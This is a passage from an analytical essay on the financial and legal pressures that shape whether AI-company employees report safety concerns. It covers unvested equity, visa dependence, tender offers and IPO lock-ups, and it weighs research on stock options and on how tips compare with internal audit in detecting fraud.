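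An employee who goes public loses most of her legal protection. Gitau and colleagues observe that even the proposed federal AI whistleblower law does not specify when an employee may go to the press. She would lose all of the bill's protection if she went outside official channels, even if those channels were plainly not working.

### Employees who have already decided to leave

Suppose the engineer has accepted a matching offer from another company and given two weeks' notice. If she reports a danger on the first day of her notice period and the company fires her immediately, she loses about $21,500 in salary and shares for the two weeks. She was already going to forfeit the $840,000 by leaving.

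Her main risks are that the new employer hears about the report and withdraws its offer, or that the old employer sues her or keeps her from selling her vested shares. Losing the offer would leave her with the full $730,000 loss from the earlier example. Under a law that offers only reinstatement and back pay, she could win her case and get $21,500 and the right to return to a job she had chosen to leave.

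The same law would do far more for an engineer who wanted to stay. If a court reinstated her after six months and counted her shares as part of her pay, she would recover the $280,000 she had missed and go back to earning $560,000 a year. Apart from her legal fees, she would be roughly where she started.

Two whistleblower lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government argue that few workers can afford to risk their livelihoods to speak up, and that the law must give them a way to recover their losses. An employee who is already leaving would suffer almost all of those losses outside the job, so restoring her old job would do little to help. A law could protect her by covering former employees, or by penalising a company that sues her or damages her chances of finding work elsewhere.

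People who are leaving a company are well placed to speak up, because they still remember the details and no longer fear being fired. A company that wants to prevent disclosures therefore has good reason to focus on their departure, as OpenAI did when it tied vested equity to its exit agreements.

### Visa holders, and couples who both work in AI

Many employees of the leading AI companies are foreign citizens on temporary visas. Gitau and colleagues say the H-1B, for specialised occupations, is the most common visa among those who might report safety violations. Others hold an O-1, for people of extraordinary ability, or an L-1, for transfers within a company. All of these depend on an employer's sponsorship, so an employee who loses her job could also lose the right to stay in the country. She could have to uproot her family and lose years of progress towards permanent residence.

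Under federal rules, these workers generally have up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. The engineer in the example needed six months to find work, so if she had been on an H-1B, she would probably have had to leave after two months.

Quitting also ends the sponsorship, but someone who quits can line up a new sponsor first. For most visa holders, this widens the gap between quitting and speaking up, because the visa adds some paperwork to a resignation but imposes a deadline the employee did not choose after a dismissal. L-1 holders have even fewer options because their visa ties them to the company that transferred them. They can't simply move to a competitor, so they may not realistically be able to quit or speak up.

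Fear of dismissal can keep an employee on a visa silent even if her employer never threatens her. She knows she could lose her right to stay in the country, and her partner and children may depend on the same sponsorship.

Couples who both work in AI have more to worry about. There seem to be no published figures on how many such couples there are, or on whether they report less often than others. If two people on the engineer's terms work for the same company, their household has $1.68 million in unvested shares there. If one of them reports, managers might suspect the other of helping, or hold the report against both. California's section 1102.5 forbids employers from punishing someone because a family member made a protected report. This helps only if the report itself qualifies, and an unmarried partner might have to argue about what "family member" means.

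Couples who work for competing companies face another kind of suspicion. When one partner reports a problem, the employer may wonder what else the two have discussed at home. Even a false suspicion could lead to an investigation, and the other partner's career could suffer even though she didn't make the decision to report.

But a second income also makes speaking up easier. If one partner loses a job, the other still earns $560,000 a year, so six months without pay is much less frightening than it would be for a single earner. A dismissed visa holder may also be able to stay in the country as the dependant of a spouse who has their own visa, though they might not be allowed to work. Couples at different companies with separate visas may therefore be better able to take the risk than a single employee, while couples at the same company have more to lose if their employer retaliates.

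### What an employee gives up by quitting

Quitting has disadvantages beyond any difference in pay. The engineer loses access to test results and internal messages, so she can no longer check whether the company has fixed the problem. Her knowledge also goes out of date quickly, because the industry releases new models every few weeks. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring could point to a specific fault because they still worked there and had seen it.

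If an employee leaves quietly, the company may learn nothing. Hirschman contrasted the detailed information in a complaint with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". He also described customers who keep switching between equally unsatisfactory suppliers. Each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them, so it may never notice the discontent. Something similar could happen if worried researchers move between AI companies. Each company would lose some people over safety and hire others who had left a competitor for the same reason.

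Resigning can also weaken a legal claim. A worker who quits has no dismissal to challenge, unless she can show that her employer made conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have felt forced to resign. Lawyers call this constructive discharge, and it is hard to prove. An engineer who resigns because her managers have become cold and stopped inviting her to meetings may have a weaker claim than if she had stayed.

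A resignation can send a message by itself, especially if a senior safety researcher leaves without another job to go to. But if she explains her reasons publicly, she takes on some of the risks of speaking up. JURIST's *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (2017) draws on a 1975 book by Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband about American officials who resigned in protest, and concludes that anyone who hopes to work at a high level in Washington again should not do the same. AI researchers may face a smaller penalty because they have more possible employers than a cabinet official does, including nonprofits that may value a public stand. In companies, Dyck, Morse and Zingales thought that an employee who discovers a fraud can best protect her reputation by changing jobs as soon as possible and saying nothing.

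Some people speak up anyway, and Hirschman's later thoughts help explain why. He came to believe that he had argued too timidly for voice. When a matter affects the public, he argued, people can find the effort to change it rewarding in itself. Customers will leave a food company if its product starts to taste worse, but they will complain if it becomes a health hazard. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of their cases. Someone with such a motive also suffers by staying silent, so a calculation based only on pay will underestimate her willingness to report. But her sense of duty won't reduce her legal bills or extend her visa.

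An employee who plans to report and leave must also decide which to do first. If she reports through a protected channel while still employed, she can see how the company responds, and she can bring a retaliation claim if it fires her. But while she waits, her managers control whether she keeps $840,000 in unvested shares. If she resigns first, she can get a new job before anyone knows what she plans to say, but by then she may no longer have the evidence to support it.

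## How does pay in shares affect willingness to report?

Suppose the share price of the engineer's company triples at the end of her first year. Her vested shares are now worth $840,000 and her unvested ones $2.52 million. If the price then holds steady, she receives $840,000 in shares in each of the next three years. Another company offers her the package she originally accepted, with the same $280,000 salary and $280,000 a year in shares. If she takes it, she earns $1.68 million less over those three years than if she stays.

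If the company fires her for reporting, her time out of work, legal fees and later pay are the same as before.

| Her income over three years, after legal fees | Original share price | After the price triples |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps her job | $1.68 million | $3.36 million |
| She quits for the $560,000 offer | $1.68 million | $1.68 million |
| The company fires her for reporting | $950,000 | $950,000 |

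Being fired still leaves her $730,000 worse off than quitting, but both now leave her much worse off than keeping quiet. If the chance of dismissal is one in four, reporting costs her $602,500 on average, up from $182,500. Quitting, which used to cost her nothing, now costs a certain $1.68 million. Reporting is now cheaper on average than quitting, unless she puts the chance of dismissal above about 70%.

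The higher price therefore gives her a reason to stay, where she can monitor the danger, and a reason to say nothing about it. The calculation is crude because the other company might improve its offer or its shares might triple. It also treats shares only as pay that stops when she leaves, but they can affect her decision in other ways.

### Losing unvested shares

An employee who loses her job normally forfeits her unvested shares, whether or not her report was right and whatever it does to the share price. The company doesn't have to threaten her, because she can work out from her vesting schedule what a dismissal would cost her on any given day.

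The vesting schedule also gives employees a reason to delay reporting. If the first quarter of a grant vests after a year, an engineer who reports a danger in her eleventh month and loses her job gets no shares, but she would keep that quarter if she waited a few more weeks. After the price triples, the engineer in the example gains another $70,000 in shares for every month she waits. She may intend to report the problem after the next instalment, but the company could release the model before then.

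This deterrent should be weakest for people whose grants have almost finished vesting. But many technology companies give staff new grants before the old ones finish vesting, so a long-serving employee may always have a few years of unvested shares. If she lost them for reporting, she couldn't be sure that a court would restore them. Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, that existing whistleblower statutes don't explicitly protect equity.

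### A fall in the share price

A damaging report could also reduce the value of the shares the engineer keeps. Suppose she keeps her job, but news of the danger lowers the share price by 10%. She holds $3.36 million in vested and unvested shares, so she loses $336,000 on paper. If the company fires her, she loses the unvested shares, and the fall in price costs her only $84,000 on the vested ones.

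Share prices tend to fall when whistleblowers come forward. The University of Georgia describes a study of 81 companies by Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal, in which investors reacted immediately to allegations of financial wrongdoing and the shares generally stayed weak for about two years. But the whistleblowers did not necessarily cause the whole slump. Call took its length as a sign that they had correctly warned of poor results to come. If a problem would have come out anyway, an employee who reports it only takes her loss sooner.

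A report can't affect the share price until investors learn of it. They may never learn of a confidential report to a manager or a government official, especially if the company fixes the problem. The effect on the price also depends on the company's size. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, so a fault in one AI model would probably move Alphabet's shares less than a similar fault would move the shares of a company that sells little besides AI.

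Insider-dealing law generally forbids an employee who knows about a danger from selling their shares before reporting it, if the danger is serious enough to matter to investors and the company has not disclosed it.

### Who decides when employees can sell

Employees of a private company depend on it for the chance to sell their vested shares. OpenAI is the largest example. According to Gitau and colleagues, it pays staff partly in restricted stock units, which become shares when they vest, and partly in profit participation units, which are a claim on its profits. It has let staff sell their holdings through a series of tender offers.

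In October 2025 about 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares. *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 36氪, reports that sellers had to have held their shares for two years and could sell at most $30 million each. Newer staff could not take part, however much their shares were worth on paper. About 75 people reached the $30 million limit, and the other 525 sold roughly $8.3 million each on average.

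In August 2026, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares, this time buying them itself instead of finding outside investors, according to unnamed sources cited in 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Former employees could sell as well as current ones, which is mildly reassuring for anyone thinking of leaving, though OpenAI may still have been able to refuse a particular person. When the company is the only buyer, it has a good deal of power over someone who needs to sell shares to pay for a lawyer.

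A stock market listing takes much of this power away. Anthropic (2026) completed its initial public offering on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Its staff no longer have to wait for another tender offer to sell, but most of their shares are subject to a lock-up, an agreement not to sell before a set date. According to the prospectus timetable in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), employees, former employees and some other insiders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Shareholders can sell another 303 million from 15 December, and the remaining locked-up shares will be released in batches over the next year.

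Anthropic set the dates when employees' shares unlock before anyone knew who might complain, so a manager who is annoyed with an employee can't quietly leave her out, as he might from a tender offer. But if she expects her report to hurt the share price, she might prefer to wait until her shares unlock, although selling them before she reports could be illegal.

xAI's parent, SpaceX, listed in June 2026, and OpenAI is expected to follow next year, according to Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on the AI industry. Alphabet has been on the stock market since Google listed in 2004, so Google DeepMind employees who receive its shares don't need tender offers either. If OpenAI lists too, tender offers will lose most of their importance at these four companies, and unvested shares will be the main way their pay ties people to them.

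Some contracts go further and let a company cancel shares that have already vested, or buy them back cheaply. OpenAI's exit contracts relied on such a threat until 2024. Before reporting anything, an employee at any of these companies should check which acts her grant agreement counts as misconduct. If they include "disclosing confidential information" and the penalty is cancellation, she could lose shares she thought she owned and might have to sue to get them back.

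Companies have ordinary reasons for most of these rules. Private companies restrict share sales partly to control who their shareholders are, and lock-ups stop insiders from selling large numbers of shares soon after a listing. Such rules can still deter a whistleblower if the company has discretion over how to apply them.

### Colleagues with shares

When Anthropic listed, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of almost $44 million each, although early employees probably own far more and recent recruits far less. If an employee's report lowered the share price by 10%, their colleagues would lose an average of over $4 million each on paper.

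Colleagues who wish no one harm can still resent a report that threatens the value of their shares. One who was about to buy a house may think the whistleblower should have waited a month, even if he agrees with her about the danger. He might stop inviting her to meetings or be less willing to back up her account. A whistleblower law can do little about colleagues who stop talking to her.

Resentment should be greatest where everyone holds a lot of stock and will soon be able to sell it. It should matter less at a big company with many other products, or when the report stays confidential and nobody's shares fall. Not everyone feels it, though. The two people at Anthropic who publicly agreed with Coxon did so only about two months before the company listed, when they presumably had a lot to lose.

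### When shares could encourage reporting

Pay in shares should arguably make employees more willing to report. Companies pay staff in shares partly to make them care about the company's long-term value. A disaster could destroy that value, so an employee who expects to hold her shares for years has a financial reason to help prevent one. If the company collapsed, she could lose her savings as well as her job, while an employee paid only in cash would lose just her job.

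The engineer's shares should encourage her to report a flaw if reporting protects their value and she is certain to keep her job. Suppose she discovers a flaw that has a 20% chance of making the shares worthless, and reporting it confidentially would cut that chance to 5% without moving the share price. If she says nothing, her $3.36 million in shares is worth $2.69 million on average. If she reports the flaw and keeps her job, the average rises to $3.19 million.

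If she speaks up and the risk of dismissal is one in four, her shares are worth $2.59 million on average, slightly less than if she keeps quiet. If the risk is one in ten, the average is $2.95 million, and her shares give her a reason to speak. The two choices are equal when the risk is about 21%. These figures include only the shares she has now, not her salary or any shares a new employer would give her.

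If all her shares had already vested, the company could not take them back by firing her, so on these figures reporting would protect her shares no matter how likely she was to be fired. The argument is therefore most convincing for long-serving employees with many vested shares that they can't sell soon. It is least convincing for a recent recruit whose shares are nearly all unvested, or for someone who can sell everything next month and expects the trouble to come next year.

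The incentive from shares also depends on the harm reaching the company. If a model helps a criminal make a weapon that hurts people, but nobody can trace the help to that model, the share price may not move at all. Even when investigators trace the harm, shares can lose no more than their whole value, so an accident that ruins the company costs an engineer who holds shares the same amount whether it kills nobody or thousands of people.

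Reporting a problem can help an employee's shares only if the report makes a difference. She can expect little benefit if she thinks her managers will ignore her or a rival will release something just as dangerous. The argument is therefore stronger for a fault that one company can repair than for the race between companies that Coxon complained about.

Employees who have already sold shares can report more easily, because someone with $8 million in the bank can hire good lawyers and live without a salary for years. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). The two-year rule in OpenAI's 2025 sale limited this security to longer-serving employees, while newer employees' wealth was still in shares they had not sold.

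### Stock options at companies that misreported their accounts

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016), the best-known study of the subject, deals with accounting. It examined the stock options that companies gave to their rank and file. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth using only when the share price is higher. Companies that misreport their accounts usually overstate their performance, which pushes up the share price. Employees with options can therefore profit while the deception lasts.

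The researchers studied 784 class-action lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2011, involving 663 companies and 1,243 company-years of alleged violations. They compared these companies with all the companies in an executive-pay database that were not accused of a violation. These details come from Columbia Business School's announcement, printed in Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016).

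Posner (2016), who summarised the results for the law firm Cooley, gives the average options granted to ordinary employees as a percentage of all the company's shares. Companies granted options on 2.49% of their shares while they were misreporting, compared with 1.62% at the other companies. The misreporting companies had granted 2.17% before the misreporting began, and granted 1.67% after it became public.

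Among companies that misreported, those with an employee whistleblower had granted options over 1.37% of their shares during the violation, while those without one had granted 2.44%, or 78% more. The gap was similar for options that employees already held, which covered 3.47% of shares at companies with a whistleblower and 6.14% at companies without one. A whistleblower here means an employee who took allegations to a regulator or the media, not one who complained only to a manager.

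Call and colleagues concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a reason to keep quiet. Rajgopal went further in the school's announcement, saying that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can make an employee less likely to report. The evidence fits that explanation, but the researchers called it "circumstantial" because they could not observe why anyone had spoken up or kept quiet.

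One reason for doubt is that these companies were already granting 2.17% before the misreporting began, well above the 1.62% at the others. Nearly two-thirds of the gap therefore existed before employees had any misreporting to keep quiet about. Some of it may reflect the kind of company that gets sued. Fast-growing technology companies, for example, tend to pay in options and have volatile share prices, and shareholders often sue after a sharp fall.

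Size could also explain part of the difference between companies with and without whistleblowers. A very large company has more employees who might notice a fraud and more journalists interested in it. It may also hand out a smaller percentage of its shares, because each percentage point is worth so much. Companies with whistleblowers would then tend to have smaller grants even if options had no effect on anyone's decision to report, so raw averages can't separate the effect of options from the effect of size.

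Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and wanted more research to rule out other explanations. One puzzle is why managers would try to buy silence with stock options. Most ordinary employees know nothing about the accounts, so a company that gave all of them extra options would spend most of the money on people with nothing to report.

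A related study, *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019), found that companies manipulated their earnings more when they gave ordinary employees more options. They did this through real business decisions, such as postponing useful spending, rather than through accounting entries. Two other reasons a company might pay in options, a shortage of cash and overpriced shares that staff are happy to accept, did not explain the link. The link was weaker where outsiders watched the company more closely.

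That makes it more plausible that options change how ordinary employees behave. But it does not show that these employees keep quiet about wrongdoing, because an employee who postpones a repair to improve this quarter's profit may not think she is doing anything wrong.

The sample is also limited to companies whose shareholders sued, so it leaves out any fraud that nobody discovered. If large option grants kept employees silent enough that a fraud never came out, the study would miss the cases where options mattered most. Some companies in the sample may have committed no fraud, since a lawsuit is only an allegation.

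Applying the result to AI companies requires some care, because options react more strongly to the share price than shares do. When the share price is $30, using an option to buy at $20 brings a gain of $10. If the price falls by a fifth to $24, the gain falls to $4, a loss of 60%. A restricted stock unit would lose only a fifth of its value. An AI employee paid in stock units would therefore lose less from a modest fall than an option holder with the same amount at stake, although she could lose her unvested units just as easily through dismissal.

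### Experiments on vesting

Unlike a study of company records, an experiment can change one condition at a time. For the working paper *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson recruited 211 people who had received stock options from an employer, most of them managers or executives. Each read about a manager who receives about 80% of his pay in options and discovers that his superior is disguising expenses as assets to inflate profits. The participants then rated how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

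The researchers varied whether a quarter of the options would vest the next day or in four years, and whether the share price was above or below the price at which the manager could buy. Willingness to report was highest, at 6.04, when the options were about to vest and were worth something. The next highest score, 5.80, came from people whose options would vest in four years and were currently worthless. The other two groups scored lower, but only the first group's lead over them was statistically significant.

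The people with the most to lose were more willing to report than a simple view of incentives would predict. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that a clear, immediate stake made them want to stop the damage. They also found another explanation, that people who plan to sell their shares first have little to fear from a fall in the price. Of the participants whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell on discovering the fraud, and most of those asked knew that this was insider trading.

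In the experiment, option holders averaged 5.69, and a comparison group of 216 people without options averaged 5.85. The difference was not statistically significant, which the researchers take as support for Sloan's doubts. But 57% of the comparison group had held options at some point, so the experiment did not cleanly compare people with and without options.

The experiment used an anonymous hotline, which limits how well its results apply to AI staff. If nobody knows who made a report, the company can't fire that person for it or leave them out of a share sale, and colleagues don't know whom to blame. The experiment therefore mainly tested the effect of a lower share price and revealed little about the effect of forfeiture, which could cost the engineer $2.52 million. It also measured only what people said they would do. All the groups scored well above the middle of the scale, and real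 employees may be less willing to report.

Two other studies looked at restricted stock, which employees can't sell until it vests and which is closer to what AI companies pay. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) describes an experiment with managers. Restricted stock could make them more likely to report than stock they were free to sell if they could earn a large reward for reporting. Without such a reward, it could make them less likely to report.

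The other study, *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022), found that people in listed companies were more willing to report when their stock took longer to vest, while people in private companies were more willing when it vested sooner. If AI staff behave the same way, a long vesting period would now encourage reporting at Anthropic and discourage it at OpenAI, and OpenAI's own listing would reverse the effect there. One study of financial incentives in other industries is weak evidence for this, but researchers could test it using Anthropic's change from a private to a listed company.

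## Do whistleblowers find more wrongdoing than internal audit?

An employee's silence does less harm if someone else would have found the problem anyway, such as internal audit, the department that checks a company's accounts and controls. Ganz and Koch argue that internal audit would often miss it. They write that in other industries whistleblower protections uncover 40% of fraud, while internal audits uncover only 16.5%. Tips do expose more fraud than internal audits, but only about half of tips come from employees, so employees' lead over internal audit is much smaller than these figures suggest.

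### Where the 40% figure comes from

Ganz and Koch took the numbers from Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a law review article about holding companies responsible for biased algorithms. Katyal wrote that nearly 40% of initial fraud detections came from "employee tips", compared with 16.5% from internal audits and 13.4% from management review. Her footnote cites a *San Francisco Chronicle* article from February 2017.

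The figures almost certainly come from the 2016 *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. It gives 39.1% for tips, 16.5% for internal audit and 13.4% for management review. The neighbouring editions don't match, with 42.2%, 14.1% and 16.0% in 2014 and 40%, 15% and 13% in 2018. The 2016 edition was also the latest when the newspaper article appeared.

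The claim changed twice as it was repeated. ACFE had counted tips from anybody, including customers, suppliers and competitors, but Katyal described them all as employee tips. Ganz and Koch then credited those tips to whistleblower protections. ACFE's figures can't support that, because they don't show which tipsters had legal protection.

### What fraud examiners report

Every two years, ACFE asks each of its certified examiners to describe the largest case of occupational fraud they have recently investigated. Occupational fraud means enriching oneself by misusing one's own employer's resources, as when a purchasing manager takes bribes from a supplier or a clerk invents expenses.

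ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on an online survey of fraud examiners conducted between July and September 2025. ACFE received 10,276 responses, of which 2,402 were usable. The usable responses came from 143 countries and territories. A case qualified only if the investigation had finished and the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud.

Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, and employees sent 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed about 24% of the frauds (0.43 × 0.55). Internal audit exposed 15%. The same calculation gives slightly lower figures for employee tips in the 2016 edition and in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024).

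| Edition | Share of frauds exposed by any tip | Share of tips from employees | Share of frauds exposed by employee tips | Share of frauds exposed by internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 39.1% | 51.5% | about 20% | 16.5% |
| 2024 | 43% | 52% | about 22% | about 14% |
| 2026 | 43% | 55% | about 24% | 15% |

In the 2016 data, employees exposed about 1.2 frauds for every one that internal audit found. Without the correction, the ratio would appear to be 2.4. In the newest edition, the ratio is about 1.6.

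Employees may have exposed a larger share of the frauds, because 14% of tips were anonymous in both 2016 and 2026. If employees sent all of those tips, they exposed up to 26% of the frauds in 2016 and 30% in 2026.

However, internal audit can't find wrongdoing at an organisation that has no internal auditors. In 2016, 38.6% of defrauded organisations with fewer than 100 employees had an internal audit department, compared with 88.3% of larger ones. The leading AI developers all belong in the larger group, where tips exposed 43.5% of frauds and internal audit exposed 18.6%. If employees sent about half of the tips in this group too, they exposed roughly 22% of frauds, slightly more than internal audit did.

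The results also depend on who answers the survey. In 2026, 39% of respondents were fraud examiners or investigators and 22% were internal auditors. An investigator usually starts work after someone makes an allegation, so her largest case probably began with a tip. An internal auditor may well choose a fraud he found himself. A survey that reached more auditors would probably give internal audit a larger share. The rule about knowing the culprit may also favour tips, since a tip often names a person, while an audit may establish only that money is missing.

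Organisations can get more tips by making them easier to send. In 2016, tips exposed 47.3% of frauds at organisations with a hotline and 28.2% at those without. Some of that gap must come from size, because large organisations are much more likely to have hotlines. Internal audit also found a larger share of frauds at organisations with hotlines (18.4% against 13.4%), so organisations that invest in one safeguard probably invest in others.

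In the 2026 survey, the typical fraud had lasted 12 months before detection, whether a tip or an internal audit exposed it. Frauds detected by automated transaction monitoring had typically lasted seven months. AI companies already record much of what their models and staff do on their computers, so software might help them detect wrongdoing sooner too.

### Who exposed alleged frauds at large companies

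In 2026, 90% of ACFE's cases involved stealing or misusing the employer's assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements. An AI company that hides a danger is more like a company that deceives its investors, because in both cases the people in charge may not want anyone to find out.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) covers deception of this kind. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, who also traced whistleblowers' careers in the study, began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits against companies. They kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed cases that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. After further checks, 216 alleged frauds remained. Nearly all such cases settle without an admission of guilt, so some may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes.

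Dyck and colleagues read roughly 800 news articles per case to decide who had exposed each fraud. They credited whoever had started the events that led to its exposure, who was not always the person the press had called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for the case.

Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%. Industry regulators and the media exposed 13% each, outside auditors 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission only 7%. When the economists gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%, probably because a journalist gains more from a big story.

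These percentages cover only frauds exposed by somebody outside the company's management and board. The economists credited the company's own governance with exposing about a third of the original cases, and they left those out of most of their analysis. Including them would lower employees' share to about 12%. Most of the excluded cases emerged after a change of management or a financial crisis, so they don't show what internal audit departments found either. The auditors in the study are accountants from outside firms. The study therefore cannot settle whether employees find more wrongdoing than internal audit does, though people often cite it to argue for whistleblowing.

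The count may also understate employees' role. If an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the economists would have credited the journalist unless the article mentioned a source. They acknowledge this, and it could matter a good deal because reporters often learn about a company from people who work there. Their classifications also changed slightly over time. In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues put employees at 19% and auditors at 14%, though employees led in both versions.

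Auditors' share changed far more, rising from 6% in the earlier part of the period to 24% in the later part, after a new standard in October 2002 gave accountants more responsibility for detecting fraud. The recent scandals at Enron and WorldCom may have made auditors more careful even without the standard. Still, 24% is well above employees' 17% share over the whole period. A low share for auditors may therefore show only that they hadn't been required to look very hard for fraud.

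### Internal reports and later lawsuits

Most of what employees report never reaches a newspaper or a court. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) used records from a firm that runs reporting systems for other companies to analyse nearly two million reports from employees of more than 1,000 listed American companies. The reports covered accounting problems, theft, harassment and workplace safety. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were smaller.

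*Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Stubben and Welch's summary of an earlier draft, compares companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. The heavier users had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9% for lawsuits and 20.4% for settlements.

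Companies that receive more complaints tend to face fewer lawsuits. Stubben and Welch think this is because every company has problems, and the number of reports reflects how good a company is at hearing about them rather than how serious they are. Managers can then fix a problem before anybody sues.

Good management could also produce this pattern, even if the reports themselves had no effect. The heavy users were older and more profitable, and companies with weak governance used their systems less. A well-run company may encourage employees to complain and also give people fewer reasons to sue. The study doesn't separate these explanations or estimate how many of the same problems an internal audit would have found.

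Even so, it should make a regulator cautious about comparing AI companies by the number of safety reports they receive. A company with 50 reports may be more dangerous than one with five, or its staff may be less afraid. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that inviting complaints encourages people to take them to the authorities, as some executives may worry. Companies that used their internal systems heavily did not have more reports to regulators.

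### Frauds that nobody finds, and frauds that never happen

All these studies cover only frauds that came to light. If most frauds stay hidden and differ from the known ones, employees' share of the known cases could be a poor guide to what they see. For example, if all five accountants in a department take part in a fraud, they have no innocent colleague to report them, and an auditor may be the only person who could find it.

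Nobody can count hidden frauds directly. ACFE's examiners estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, which ACFE projects to be more than $5.5 trillion worldwide. The losses in its 2,402 cases total about $3.4 billion, less than a thousandth of that. The rest could include frauds that were detected, since the survey covers only one case per examiner and most investigators never took part. The 5% is also an opinion, and people who investigate fraud for a living may overestimate how common it is.

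Counts of detected frauds also leave out the frauds that audits deter. Suppose a company's staff would commit 100 thefts a year if nobody checked the accounts, and regular audits deter 60 of them. Tips lead to the discovery of 17 of the remaining 40, internal auditors find six, and the other 17 are discovered in other ways. In a survey, tips would account for 43% of detections and internal audit for 15%, much like ACFE's results, even though the audits prevented ten times as many thefts as they caught.

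There is some evidence that audits limit fraud more than their share of detections suggests. In ACFE's 2026 survey, organisations that carried out surprise audits had a 50% lower median loss and detected frauds in half the time. But these organisations may simply be better run. Whistleblowers also deter wrongdoing, since a manager who expects his staff to report him has a reason to behave, and the surveys don't measure that effect either.

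It can also be hard to say whether a tip or an audit found a fraud. In the 2016 survey, 12.3% of whistleblowers went first to internal audit, which would be about 5% of all cases. ACFE counts these as tips, although the auditors may have done most of the work of proving the fraud. An audit can also depend on what an employee reveals, as when an auditor asks a clerk about a strange invoice and she tells him what she has suspected for months. Without that conversation, she might have kept quiet and he might have accepted the invoice. Surveys that record one method per fraud have to credit either the tip or the audit.

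A legislator choosing between a whistleblower law and compulsory audits needs to know how many more dangers each would reveal, not just the share of frauds that employees and audits expose now. Employees already expose 24% of frauds, but a new law might add very few if the people who now keep quiet have reasons that the law can't change. Compulsory audits might reveal many more at companies that have never been audited, even though audits find only 15% of frauds today.

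### How much of this applies to AI safety?

Employees tend to learn about fraud without looking for it. Dyck and colleagues found that people with inside information were about 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud than those who relied on public information. At Northeast Utilities, an employee who was trying to maintain safety standards encountered misconduct by management. A safety tester at an AI company could encounter misconduct in the same way.

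The advantage of inside information disappeared when the economists gave more weight to the largest frauds. Outsiders apparently investigate when enough money or fame is at stake. But a short seller who can study a listed company's accounts can't test a model the company hasn't released, and regulators don't routinely inspect AI developers the way they inspect drug companies. So insiders may matter more in AI than in fraud, even for the most serious dangers.

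Internal audit is also likely to be weaker when the problem is a decision by senior executives, such as releasing a model before the tests are finished. Whistleblowers in ACFE's 2016 survey seem to have understood this. Those who suspected an executive or another senior manager most often went to the board or its audit committee (22.2%), followed by law enforcement or a regulator (20.4%, compared with 7.4% for all frauds). Internal audit was not among their three most common choices, although it was a common choice for frauds in operations and customer service, where the suspects are usually junior.

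### Warnings about harm that hasn't happened

When examiners report a fraud to ACFE, the money has usually gone and they are reasonably sure who took it. A warning about an AI model may concern harm that hasn't happened yet. If a tester reports that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and the company fixes the problem, there is no loss, culprit or finished case to count, so a survey like ACFE's would miss the reports that worked best.

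It would also be hard to tell later whether a warning had been right. Suppose a tester correctly estimates that releasing a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The company releases it anyway, and nothing goes wrong. We should expect that outcome 98 times out of 100, but her managers may conclude that she was wrong and take her less seriously next time. If another tester had put the risk at one in a million, one safe release wouldn't be enough to tell which of them was right.

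Fraud examiners can compare what someone did with a contract, a bank statement or an accounting rule, though they disagree too. AI researchers with the same test results may disagree about whether a model is dangerous at all. The evidence from fraud is therefore most useful for reports of specific facts that an investigator can check in the company's records, such as a test that the company falsely said it had run, or a monitoring system that someone had switched off. The two OpenAI employees' warning about poor monitoring was a report of this kind, but no internal auditor could have confirmed or refuted Jacob Coxon's complaint about the race between companies.

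The fraud studies also can't show how often reports are mistaken. ACFE includes only cases in which the examiner was reasonably sure of the culprit, so it leaves out every tip that turned out to be false. Dyck and colleagues began with lawsuits, most of which had ended in a substantial settlement. Suppose employees send 1,000 tips and 240 expose real fraud, while auditors raise 200 concerns and 150 prove correct. The employees have found more fraud, but someone has also had to investigate their 760 false alarms.

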